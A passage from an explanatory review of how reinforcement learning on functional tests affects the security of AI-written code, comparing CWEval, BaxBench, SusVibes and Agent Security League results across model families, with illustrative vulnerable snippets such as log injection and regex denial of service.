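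*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a way of updating beliefs, with the old probabilities as the prior and the reward as evidence. Passing the three functional tests is equally strong evidence for the leaking function and the repaired one, so their relative odds stay the same. On this view, the Veracode executive's explanation is compatible with the critics' argument about rewards, because the 40% comes from earlier training, including the public code in pretraining, and the test-passing reward does not reduce it.

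### How far real training departs from the formula

Fan notes that GRPO only approximates the objective behind this formula. The differences matter most when trainers drop the drift penalty. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that, without that penalty, a pass/fail reward gives the same score to all models that always answer correctly. A model that always wrote the leaking `read_from_folder` would get the highest possible reward, as would one that always wrote the repaired version.

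Lochab and colleagues also show that GRPO tends to favour whichever correct solution is already more common. The model samples that solution more often, so it gets more upward updates and becomes more common still. A solution too rare to appear in a group of samples gets no upward updates. They confirmed this in a toy problem, where probability ended up concentrated on the correct answer the model had initially preferred.

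Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, come closer to the neutral case. In their idealized version of GRPO, each answer's probability grows at a rate that depends only on its score, so correct answers keep their relative probabilities. Random variation in the samples can still shift these relative probabilities over time, and nothing pulls them back. Lochab and colleagues instead let the size of an update depend on how often an answer appears, so they predict a systematic push towards more common answers.

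If Lochab and colleagues' pattern applies to security, a model that usually omits a check should come to omit it more often, and one that usually includes it should include it more often. This prediction is uncertain because the same problem can have several secure and insecure solutions. A model might write secure programs 60% of the time, split evenly among three styles, and insecure programs 40% of the time in a single style. The insecure style would then be the most common, and training could favour it. Lochab and colleagues' larger experiments were on mathematics problems, so they provide no direct evidence about security.

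### Conflict

Under conflict, secure programs earn less reward than insecure ones, and training removes security checks. The simplest cause is a penalty for length or running time. Suppose the trainer deducts 0.1 from the reward of any working program that contains the check, because the check makes it longer or slower. In the example above, working, secure programs would then get a factor of about 14 instead of 19. After training, about 94% of programs would work, and the insecure share of the working ones would rise from 40% to 47%.

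Conflict can also arise without any such disadvantage if models often get their security checks wrong. Suppose that GRPO samples 16 versions of a function. Eight have no check, and seven of these pass. The other eight have a check, but three of them reject legitimate file names, so only five pass. Each passing program gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failing one gets about −1.73. The advantages total +2.3 for the programs without a check and −2.3 for those with one. If the update affects the general habit of adding checks, it makes the model less likely to add one, even though five of the eight checks were correct. A model that can tell overly strict checks from accurate ones could instead learn to write better checks, and the conflict would fade.

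Experiments with prompts suggest that this kind of mistake is common. When Al Mamun and Uddin asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for code that was secure as well as functional, the share of programs that passed security tests rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that passed functional tests fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that passed both kinds of tests rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) also found that security guidance consistently lowered functional correctness. The guidance made some insecure solutions secure, but broke others that had been both correct and secure.

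Wu and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they added one sentence about security to every task. None of the four models' functional pass rates changed by more than about three percentage points, and three of the models wrote far more code that was both functional and secure. So the trade-off may depend on the model, the task and the wording.

The evidence on whether security takes extra work is also mixed. Wu and colleagues found that within a given model and type of task, secure attempts mostly took about as many steps as insecure ones, which counts against the idea that security takes extra time. However, *SecureVibe* (2026) compared working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the secure ones more often included planning and testing aimed at the relevant security problem. An agent might do this work without taking more steps. In that case, a penalty on steps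 would do little to discourage the work, but a penalty on total text might.

A related problem can occur after training, when an agent repairs its own code until it passes functional tests. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) had agents write programs that implement network protocols. For web requests, 25% of attacks succeeded against the code that the model MiniMax-2.5 wrote without tests. When the model had tests to work with, its code passed all of them, but 42% of attacks succeeded. The paper explains that repairs made to pass the tests can introduce new weaknesses. In a third set-up the figure was 25% again, so this example is suggestive and does not establish a general rule.

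### Spillover

Under spillover, a model that learns to write working code also learns to write more secure code. For example, a C function might copy a user's name into a space of 64 characters. A longer name can overwrite neighbouring memory, which attackers may be able to exploit. If a functional test uses a name of 100 characters, a function that doesn't check the length may crash, and the model then gets no reward. Training therefore favours length checks. The model may also start adding them to functions whose tests use only short names, where nothing rewards them directly.

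The same could happen with other habits of careful programming, such as handling unexpected inputs or using a well-designed library. Wang and Huang allow for this in their theory. When qualities are correlated, effort spent on a scored one can also improve an unscored one, which reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

Spillover should help most where a secure program looks like a well-written one. Wu and colleagues found this pattern among their six agents, which wrote functional and secure code for about 34% of the tasks involving memory safety but for fewer than 1% of those involving information exposure. A programmer can see from the code alone that a memory copy needs a length check, but has to know who will view a web page to decide which personal details it should withhold. If the task description leaves that out, functional tests probably won't teach the model to find out.

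### What each case predicts

Cannavale and colleagues use two measures that help tell the cases apart. The functionality-security gap is the share of tasks a model can solve with working code, minus the share it can solve with code that is working and secure. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working code that is insecure. For single attempts at one task, the gap equals the conditional vulnerability rate multiplied by the share of programs that work.

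The table continues the earlier example. For spillover, it assumes that training halves the conditional vulnerability rate.

| Case | Programs that work | Conditional vulnerability rate | Gap (working but insecure) | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Neutral | 95% | 40% | 38% | 57% |
| Conflict | 94% | 47% | 44% | 50% |
| Spillover | 95% | 20% | 19% | 76% |

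The gap widens in the neutral case even though working code is no less secure than before, so a widening gap is not evidence that training damages security. With strong spillover, the gap barely changes because the model writes much more working code. It would shrink noticeably only if the conditional vulnerability rate fell well below 21%. That rate is a better guide to how training affects security, because it stays level in the neutral case, rises under conflict and falls under spillover.

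Researchers often allow several attempts per task, which affects how to read published figures. With ten independent attempts in the neutral example, the chance of at least one working program before training is 99.9%, and the chance of at least one that is also secure is 97.2%. This gap of 2.7 percentage points shrinks to 0.02 after training. A gap measured over ten attempts can therefore almost vanish while the insecure share of working code stays at 40%. Any remaining gap comes mostly from tasks that the model almost never solves securely.

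The other complication is that benchmarks average over many tasks. Suppose a model solves an easy task 90% of the time, with 20% of the working programs insecure, and a hard task 10% of the time, with 80% insecure. Over both tasks, 26% of its working programs are insecure. If the neutral formula is applied to each task with the same factor of 19, the model solves the easy task 99% of the time and the hard one 68% of the time, and the insecure share of all its working programs rises to 44%. The insecure share within each task stays the same, but more of the working programs now come from the hard task. If the harder tasks were the safer ones, the overall rate would fall instead. A change in a benchmark's overall rate is therefore weak evidence of either conflict or spillover unless the rate also changes within individual tasks.

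## Are newer models' functions more secure as well as more often correct?

Newer models generally write more secure functions than their predecessors, but no model writes secure functions reliably. The best evidence comes from researchers who gave successive versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and several Chinese models the same programming tasks, then tested every program for correctness and security. In most model families, newer versions have a smaller share of working code that is insecure. That share is still well above zero in the best models, and some newer models make mistakes that older ones avoided.

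### Testing the same program for both properties

Researchers used to measure function on one set of tasks and security on another, which can hide a loss of function. Peng and colleagues tested a version of Meta's CodeLlama that other researchers had fine-tuned with SafeCoder, a method for teaching models to write secure code. In the earlier, separate evaluations, the fine-tuned model wrote much more secure code than the original and was no worse at programming. But on CWEval, which runs both functional and security tests on each program, only 15.4% of its programs worked, compared with 30.8% for the original. The share that were both working and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code at all.

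For each of CWEval's 119 tasks, the model receives the start of a source file, with the imports it may use, the first line of a function and a comment describing what the function should do. It then writes the rest. The tasks are in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, and the descriptions had to meet three requirements:

- The task must involve something an attacker could abuse, such as a web address supplied by a visitor.
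- The description must not hint at security. The researchers avoided even words like "safe" and "unsafe" in variable names, in order to imitate users who don't think about vulnerabilities.
- The description must be clear enough that a capable model will usually pass the functional tests, so that a failure doesn't merely reflect confusion about the request.

The security tests for C compile the program with AddressSanitizer, which reports attempts to read or write outside the memory the program has set aside. Other tests check whether a database is still intact after an attempt to insert malicious commands into a query.

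Researchers score a model by having it write many programs for each task and applying the pass@k formula twice, once counting the programs that pass the functional tests (func@k) and once counting those that also pass the security tests (func-sec@k). Func-sec@k is the probability that at least one of k programs both works and is secure. The functionality-security gap is func@k minus func-sec@k.

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and a model writes 100 programs for each. On the first task, 90 programs work and 60 of those are secure. On the second, 80 work and none are secure. Then func@1 is 0.85, func-sec@1 is 0.30 and the gap is 0.55. Of the 170 working programs, 110 are insecure, so the conditional vulnerability rate is 65%. With 50 attempts per task, func@50 is 1 and func-sec@50 is 0.5, because the model is certain to produce a secure solution to the first task and never produces one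 for the second. The gap at one attempt is therefore the chance that a developer who accepts the first answer gets code that works but is insecure. The gap at 50 attempts mostly reflects the share of tasks that the model can't solve securely at all.

Dividing the gap at one attempt by func@1 also gives 65%, so readers can calculate the rate for a whole benchmark from published scores, even when researchers report it only for individual weaknesses.

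### Why a scanner alone is a poor measure

Many earlier studies judged security with static analysis, which takes less work than writing attacks but can miss most of the insecure code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the developers of SecurityEval, an earlier benchmark. They examined code that GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, had written for their tasks, and looked in each sample for the weakness that its task targeted. The static analyzer CodeQL found it in 18% of the samples, and manual inspection found it in 74%.

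Scanners also differ in how much they miss, so their scores are hard to compare. The scanner in CyberSecEval, for example, caught 79% of the samples that people had labelled insecure. Comparing versions of a model with the same scanner is risky too, because a newer model may write the same mistake in a style the rules don't cover, which would improve its score without making its code safer.

Manual inspection has its own errors, since a reviewer may count a weakness that no attacker could exploit. CWEval avoids this by failing a program only if an attack succeeds. But its attacks can't cover every flaw, so Cannavale and colleagues treat their measurements of the gap as a lower bound.

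### GPT, Claude and Llama

Cannavale and colleagues ran four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on CWEval. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Each of the 12 models wrote ten programs per task, for a total of 14,280. In all three families, functional correctness (func@10) soon levelled off at around 90% or a little more, which left little room for improvement. The table shows the newest version in each family. Its last column comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty.

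| Newest version | func-sec@10 | Gap at ten attempts | Change in the gap since the oldest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.5% | 10 points | −21.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 17.7 points | −12.9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% | 25.2 points | no clear change |

Cannavale and colleagues call the improvement in proprietary models "marginal" in their abstract and elsewhere put it at about 5 percentage points. That figure matches only an early step in each family. The gap narrowed by 4.7 points between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and by 4.4 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over all four versions, the GPT gap narrowed by 21.6 points, to 10 points, a reduction of roughly two thirds, while Claude's narrowed by about two fifths.

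The title *Smarter, but Not Safer* therefore describes these two families poorly. Their functional scores had mostly levelled off, so most of the improvement was in security. The title fits Llama better, but Llama 4 Scout, the last model in that family, uses 17 billion parameters at a time, compared with 70 billion for its predecessors, and a larger Llama 4 model might have done better. The researchers also turned off GPT-5.2's step-by-step reasoning to make it comparable with older versions, so its score may understate how well it performs for users.

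### Seven families and 380,800 programs

Santos de Moura and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 32 models from seven families. Google and OpenAI keep their models' weights private. The other five families are Chinese and release weights that anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. The researchers took three successive flagship models from each family, the newest being GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026, plus smaller or cheaper versions where these existed. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800, though the researchers reused existing results for four older models.

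In every family, the newest flagship had a higher func-sec@1 than the oldest. The gap also narrowed by a statistically significant amount in every family at either one or 50 attempts, but it did not close in any of them. At one attempt, the gap is the share of programs that worked but failed a security test, and among the newest flagships it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

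The table shows how many percentage points the gap changed from the oldest flagship to the middle and newest ones. Negative numbers mean a narrower gap, and a dash means the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

| Family | Middle, 1 attempt | Newest, 1 attempt | Middle, 50 attempts | Newest, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −20.5 | −17.5 | −18.1 | −14.8 |
| Google | −6.5 | – | −11.4 | −10.7 |
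| DeepSeek | – | −9.4 | −11.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | – | −5.6 | – | −8.5 |
| Z.ai | – | −4.6 | +4.2 | −7.7 |
| Qwen | – | −5.0 | +7.4 | – |
| Moonshot | – | −3.7 | +3.6 | – |

Progress was uneven. OpenAI's gap narrowed sharply between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not narrow it further. Three Chinese families had a wider gap at 50 attempts in the middle version than in the first, so those models had lost the ability to solve some tasks securely. Of the three, the gap widened most in Qwen 3 Coder, a model specialized for programming, which was clearly less secure than the other Qwen flagships on six of the 16 weaknesses the researchers examined most closely. This may support criticism of coding-focused training, but Qwen 3 Coder also differs from the other two flagships in not reasoning before it answers.

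The smaller changes in the table are less certain than the larger ones. With 28 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about one would appear significant by chance even if nothing had changed. The changes for OpenAI, and most of those for DeepSeek, are far too large for this to matter.

These results are also evidence against the idea that open-weight models lag behind on security. Cannavale and colleagues found that open-weight models had stagnated, but the only open-weight family they tested was Llama. In the larger study, DeepSeek's gap at 50 attempts narrowed about as much as OpenAI's. At one attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap was 0.28, close to Llama 4 Scout's 0.296.

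Choosing a cheaper model from the same family can mean less secure code. Santos de Moura and colleagues made 22 comparisons between a flagship and its smaller sibling. Thirteen showed no clear difference, and in eight the smaller model had the wider gap. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash writes working code nearly as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but less of its code is secure. In the remaining comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash's gap at one attempt was 4.8 points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

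Contamination could make progress look faster than it is. CWEval has been public since January 2025, along with a secure solution to each task, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. But contamination can't explain why the models still fail on some weaknesses, because the solutions to those tasks are public too.

### Did working code become safer?

If test-passing rewards are neutral for security, working code becomes more common but the share of it that is insecure stays the same. Google's models are a useful check on this prediction because their functional correctness rose more than that of most families. Peng and colleagues found that 69.0% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's programs worked, and 38.1% both worked and were secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that func@1, the rate of working programs, had risen to 0.94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the gap between the two rates had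 barely changed. Neither paper gives the share of working programs that are insecure for the whole benchmark, so the rates below and the neutral prediction are calculated from the published scores.

| | Programs that work | Conditional vulnerability rate | Gap (working but insecure) | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| Neutral prediction at Gemini 3.1 Pro's func@1 | 94% | 45% | 42% | 52% |
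| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 30% | 28% | 66% |

The insecure share of working code fell from 45% to about 30%, and the gap stayed nearly constant only because there was much more working code. If the share had stayed at 45%, the gap would have widened by 11 points.

The overall rate can also fall because the mix of tasks changes, as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard task. The gap at one attempt is a stronger test. If the insecure share of working code on a task stays the same and more programs work, the gap on that task can't shrink. So a narrower gap means that, on at least some tasks, working code became more secure or the model got worse at making code work.

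Google's gap narrowed by only 2.7 points at one attempt, which could be chance. A change in the mix of tasks therefore remains a possible but unlikely explanation, since almost all of the new working code would have to come from tasks where such code was already secure. OpenAI's result is much clearer. Its gap narrowed by 17.5 points while func@1 rose, so its working code must have become more secure. The calculated conditional vulnerability rate fell from 38% for GPT-4o to between 13% and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

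These figures are evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that models' working code becomes less secure as the models improve. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of test-passing rewards, because companies also change the training data, the model's size and how long it reasons from one version to the next.

### Weaknesses that persist

Two weaknesses have hardly improved in any family. One is log injection (CWE-117). Many programs keep a log, a text file with one event per line, which administrators read when something goes wrong. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that models typically build each entry by inserting the user's message unchanged:

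```python
entry = f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

If the message contains a line break, the text after it starts a new line in the log. An attacker can make that line look like a real entry, for example a record showing that an administrator deleted a file. Removing line breaks from `msg` prevents this. The other persistent weakness is HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), which is the same mistake in the headers that a website sends to a visitor's browser. In both cases, almost all of the working code from nearly every model is insecure.

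A lack of ability doesn't explain this, since GPT-5 protected more than half of its working programs against response splitting, and the fix takes a single step. GPT-5.6 Sol then lost part of that gain. Models may not treat a log message as something an attacker would use, and functional tests with one-line messages don't reward them for doing so. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models also passed only 12% of the log injection tasks, while the average security pass rate stayed flat at 55% to 56%.

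Results for path traversal, the flaw in `read_from_folder`, vary widely by model. Cannavale and colleagues found it in all of GPT-4 Turbo's working code on the relevant tasks and in 18% of GPT-5.2's, although their chart shows 0% for GPT-5.2. The rate fell from 99% to 44% for Claude Sonnet and stayed near 100% for Llama. Of the newest models in the larger study, only GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro left fewer than half of their working programs open to this attack. In contrast, every family improved on server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker tricks a server into contacting an address the attacker chooses.

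### Weaknesses that came back

Some newer models have weaknesses that their predecessors lacked. One is the out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), in which a program reads past the end of its data and may reveal whatever is stored next to it. On the relevant tasks, Cannavale and colleagues found this flaw in none of the working code from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in 90% of the working code from GPT-4.1 and all of it from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They attribute this to newer models attempting more elaborate, low-level optimizations in C and C++, where older ones wrote simpler code. Santos de Moura and colleagues also found that OpenAI's newest models did worse on this weakness than its oldest ones, but no other model family in their study ended up worse than it began.

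Another example is uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400), which lets an attacker freeze a program by making it do an enormous amount of work. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek all regressed on it, for the same reason. When a task called for searching a text, older models looked for the exact characters, while newer ones treated the search term as a regular expression, a small language for describing patterns. The following two functions illustrate the difference:

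```python
import re

def count_plain(term, text):
    return text.count(term)

def count_pattern(term, text):
    return len(re.findall(term, text))
```

Both find the word `cat` twice in `cat and cat`, so a functional test with ordinary words can't distinguish them. But an attacker could search for `(a+)+$` in a text made of thirty a's followed by a b. The plain search finishes at once. The other search treats `(a+)+$` as a pattern that matches one or more groups of a's at the end of the text. There is no match, but Python tries more than 500 million ways of dividing the a's into groups before it stops, and each additional a doubles that number.

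The pattern search can also find every word that begins with `c` and ends with `t`. A user might prefer it, and a test that included such a pattern would reward it. Greater capability can therefore bring new, unintended weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues leave open whether newer models' training favours such general solutions.

Other regressions each affected a single model family. Eval injection (CWE-95), in which a program runs a user's text as code, returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro after Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated it. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest compact model, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses. Developers who upgrade may therefore become more exposed to some attacks even when a family's average security improves.

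Scores for individual weaknesses are less reliable than the overall scores. Several of CWEval's weakness types have only one or two tasks, so a jump from 0% to 100% could reflect a single function that a newer model writes differently. The explanation for CWE-400 is more convincing than the numbers alone because the researchers read the programs and found the same change in three model families. The same weakness can also be much riskier in one programming language than in another, which an average hides.

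### Complete web applications

CWEval tests one function at a time. BaxBench, a benchmark that also checks both correctness and security, tests complete backends. A backend is the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers users' requests. BaxBench has 28 scenarios, such as a service where people register and log in. Models write each one in 14 frameworks (toolkits for building web applications) across six programming languages, which makes 392 tasks.

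The model receives a description of an application and a formal list of the requests the application must answer. Software then runs the application in an isolated environment and sends it requests, first to test its functions and then to attack it. Because the tests use web requests, the same attack can be used on applications written in any language. The software can also inspect the application's files, database and use of computing resources, for example to check whether an attack reached a file outside the permitted folder. In the original experiments, attacks succeeded against about half of the applications that worked.

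More recent models do better. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 81% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's applications worked and 60% were working and secure, so about 26% of the working ones were insecure. Part of the improvement over the original experiments may come from a change in the tests, since the researchers left out attacks on resource consumption, which they found were often spurious. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56.1% for working and secure applications on BaxBench's own leaderboard.

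Farinha also ran the 28 scenarios himself, with one attempt each and no mention of security in the prompt. In one Python framework, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 26 working applications, of which 17 (65%) were secure. For the newer Claude Opus 4.7, run as a coding agent, 16 of 23 working applications (70%) were secure in that framework and 18 of 24 (75%) in another. These samples are too small to show whether the newer model is better. For Opus 4.5 alone, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 81%.

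BaxBench probably makes applications look more secure than they are. Von Arx and colleagues built a system in which a language model invents scenarios and writes functional tests and attacks for them. The system keeps an attack only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of an application and fails against a repaired one. The new attacks it wrote for BaxBench's 28 scenarios succeeded against more than twice as many working applications as the human experts' attacks did. In some scenarios that involve handling files, for example, the experts had tested only for path traversal, while the new attacks also tried to run commands on the server. The researchers checked all 71 new attacks by hand and found only one that was unsound.

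They then created 40 new scenarios, grouped by how many different requests an application must handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again had the best scores. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Scenarios | Applications that work | Working and secure | Insecure share of working applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench (28) | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| New, easy (10) | 81% | 36% | 56% |
| New, medium (20) | 84% | 40% | 52% |
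| New, hard (10) | 83% | 25% | 70% |

The model's functional score hardly changed from one set to the next, but its security score fell by a third or more. Stricter attacks may explain some of the drop, and so may the model's familiarity with BaxBench's scenarios, which were already public. The hard scenarios also give an attacker more opportunities because they test for 3.5 types of weakness on average, compared with 1.6 for the easy ones, and one successful attack makes an application count as insecure. Across all 40 new scenarios, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet each produced working and secure applications about 28% of the time, so a more recent model isn't always safer.

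BaxBench also has faults that make models look worse. Farinha found that the security tests for two of the 28 scenarios always end without a result, so no application can count as secure there, which caps the score at about 93%. Some functional tests also penalize security precautions. One registers a user with the password `pass1`, so an application that requires at least eight characters fails.

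## Do coding agents write secure code in real repositories?

When coding agents add security-sensitive features to existing projects, most of the working code they write is insecure. The best agents now write working, secure code for about 37% of such features. Researchers chose these features because developers had once got them wrong, so the rates don't describe everyday programming. In an audit of ordinary bug fixes from SWE-bench, confirmed flaws were much rarer, although one model introduced far more of them than human developers did.

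### How a past security fix becomes a task

SusVibes, the benchmark behind *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, has 186 tasks from 100 open-source Python projects and covers 79 CWE types. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in plain language and accepting the result with little review.) Each task begins with a commit, a recorded change to a project, in which a developer repaired a known vulnerability. An automated pipeline, which itself relies on coding agents, then does the following:

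1. It goes back to the version of the project just before the repair, where the feature exists but has the flaw.
2. It deletes the feature, along with enough surrounding code that either the flawed or the repaired version would fill the hole.
3. It writes a request for the missing feature in the style of a GitHub issue, without mentioning security.
4. It checks that the request justifies every line of the repaired version. If it doesn't, the pipeline deletes a larger piece and writes a new request.
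5. It takes the functional tests from the project as it stood before the repair, and the security tests from those the developer added with the repair.

For the reports folder, this would mean deleting `read_from_folder` and asking for a function that returns a report by name. The tests that open `march.txt` and the other reports would be the functional tests, and `test_no_escape` would be the security test.

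The pipeline keeps a task only if the project without the feature fails the tests, the flawed version passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, and the repaired version passes both. About 20,000 recorded repairs yielded 200 such tasks. Five software engineers then checked whether the security tests would also accept secure solutions that differed from the original developer's. They judged that 6.5% of the tests depended on details of the original repair, and that another 44% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. After they revised the tests, 186 tasks remained.

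These tasks are much larger than the ones in CWEval. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solution edits 175 lines. An average task has 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests.

The feature requests don't mention security, but in the main experiments the researchers added a line to the prompt telling the agent to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. Agents without this general reminder might score lower than the published results.

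### What the first agents wrote

The researchers combined four models with three harnesses, which are the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. Two of the harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, are open source, and the third is Claude Code. Each agent had one attempt at each task. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of tasks with a working solution, and the second is the share with a working and secure solution.

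| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0% / 11.8% | 21.5% / 5.4% | 18.3% / 6.5% | 37.1% / 12.9% |
| OpenHands | 53.2% / 11.8% | 36.0% / 9.1% | 19.9% / 8.1% | 50.5% / 10.8% |
| Claude Code | 41.4% / 5.9% | 40.3% / 8.6% | 12.9% / 3.8% | 34.9% / 6.5% |

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 solved the most tasks, 106 of 186, but only 22 of those solutions were secure, so about 79% were vulnerable. Across all 12 combinations of agent and model, the share of working solutions that were vulnerable ranged from 59% to 86%.

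One of the insecure solutions was for the website framework Django. The agent had to write `verify_password`, which compares the password a visitor types with the one on record. Websites store passwords in a scrambled form called a hash, and computing a hash is deliberately slow, to hinder attackers who try millions of guesses. Some accounts have no usable password, for example because their owners sign in through another service. In simplified form, the agent's function did this:

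```python
def verify_password(password, stored):
    if password is None or not is_usable(stored):
        return False
    return slow_hash_matches(password, stored)
```

The secure version does some pointless work before refusing:

```python
def verify_password(password, stored):
    if password is None or not is_usable(stored):
        slow_hash("anything")
        return False
    return slow_hash_matches(password, stored)
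```

Both versions refuse the login, so a functional test that checks the answer can't distinguish them. But Django also computes a hash when the username doesn't exist, so that the reply takes about as long as it would for a real account. With the agent's version, a login attempt on an account without a usable password gets a noticeably faster reply than one with an invented username. An attacker can try many usernames, time the replies, and learn which accounts exist. The attacker can use that list to send fraudulent emails or to try passwords stolen from other sites.

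In another task, the agent had to rebuild the part of a web library that tracks who is logged in. The agent's code recorded when a session began and how long it should last, but never checked whether it had expired. A session cookie stolen months earlier would still have worked, and a test that used only fresh sessions would not have detected the flaw.

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 was less likely to produce working code, or code that was both working and secure, on tasks that involved more files. Where the reference solution edited a single file, the agent produced working code for 66.9% of tasks and working, secure code for 15.4%. Of the 33 tasks that required edits to more than two files, it produced working code for 10 and working, secure code for one.

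The two Gemini models offer a small test of whether better programming brings better security. Under OpenHands, the share of tasks with working code rose from 19.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, while the conditional vulnerability rate rose from 59% to 79%. Much of that rise could come from the newer model solving harder tasks, so the researchers also compared the models only on tasks that all four had solved. On those tasks, the secure share, averaged over the three harnesses, was 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. This drop fits the conflict case, in which working code becomes less secure, but it is weak evidence of harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 24 to 37 tasks in each harness, so the shared set was small, and under SWE-agent the newer model was more secure. The result does count against any strong spillover from function to security.

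### Newer agents in the Agent Security League

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools to software developers, runs newer agents on SusVibes and publishes the results as the Agent Security League. It uses an earlier version of the benchmark, with 200 tasks, and excludes those whose security tests require details a programmer is very unlikely to guess. Its percentages imply that 179 tasks remain. As in the original experiments, the agent gets a general reminder about security. It can use the functional tests while it works but cannot see the security tests.

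In the June 2026 table of Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, two agents tied for the highest functional score, each producing working code for 84.9% of the tasks. Both used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, one with GPT-5.5 and the other with Claude Opus 4.6. The code was also secure for 24.0% of the tasks with GPT-5.5 and 11.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. That is 43 secure solutions against 20, out of 152 working ones each, a difference too large to put down to chance.

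Functional scores can also differ while security stays nearly the same. GPT-5.5 produced 112 working solutions and 40 secure ones in Codex, OpenAI's harness, compared with 152 working and 43 secure in Cursor.

Scores have risen considerably since then. The table below lists models from older to newer within each harness. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Harness and model | Working | Working and secure | Conditional vulnerability rate |
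|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 59% |

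The Fable 5.2 entry comes from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* (November 2026), which puts the model level with Fable 5.1 on security. Endor Labs has published both 37.4% and 36.9% for Fable 5.1, a difference of one solution. The fall in Fable 5.2's functional score is misleading because Endor Labs excluded 63 solutions that it judged the model had recalled from training, whether or not they worked. The 43% rate is therefore hard to compare with the others.

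For a while, the Claude models followed the neutral case closely. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in Claude Code, the share of tasks with working code rose from 45.3% to 78.2%, while about 86% of the working code was insecure for both models. Later models departed from this pattern, with Opus 5 matching Opus 4.8's functional score but producing more than twice as many secure solutions. Security can evidently improve without a gain in measured function, though the table doesn't show which change in training or data was responsible.

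In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) notes that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were almost equally secure, with 42.9% and 41.5% of their working solutions passing the security tests. Haynes takes the similarity between two companies' models as a sign that the difficulty lies in the problem itself. Two close scores from one month are weak evidence for that, especially as both had risen from about 30% in the previous models. The stronger, practical point is that a developer who has only the functional tests can't tell which 67 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions are secure.

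### How far to trust the League's scores

Endor Labs has a commercial interest in these results. The page with the June table advertises AURI, its product for making coding agents more secure, and low security scores help to sell it. The company has also changed scores after publishing them. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.8% for working and secure code at the League's launch and 11.2% by June.

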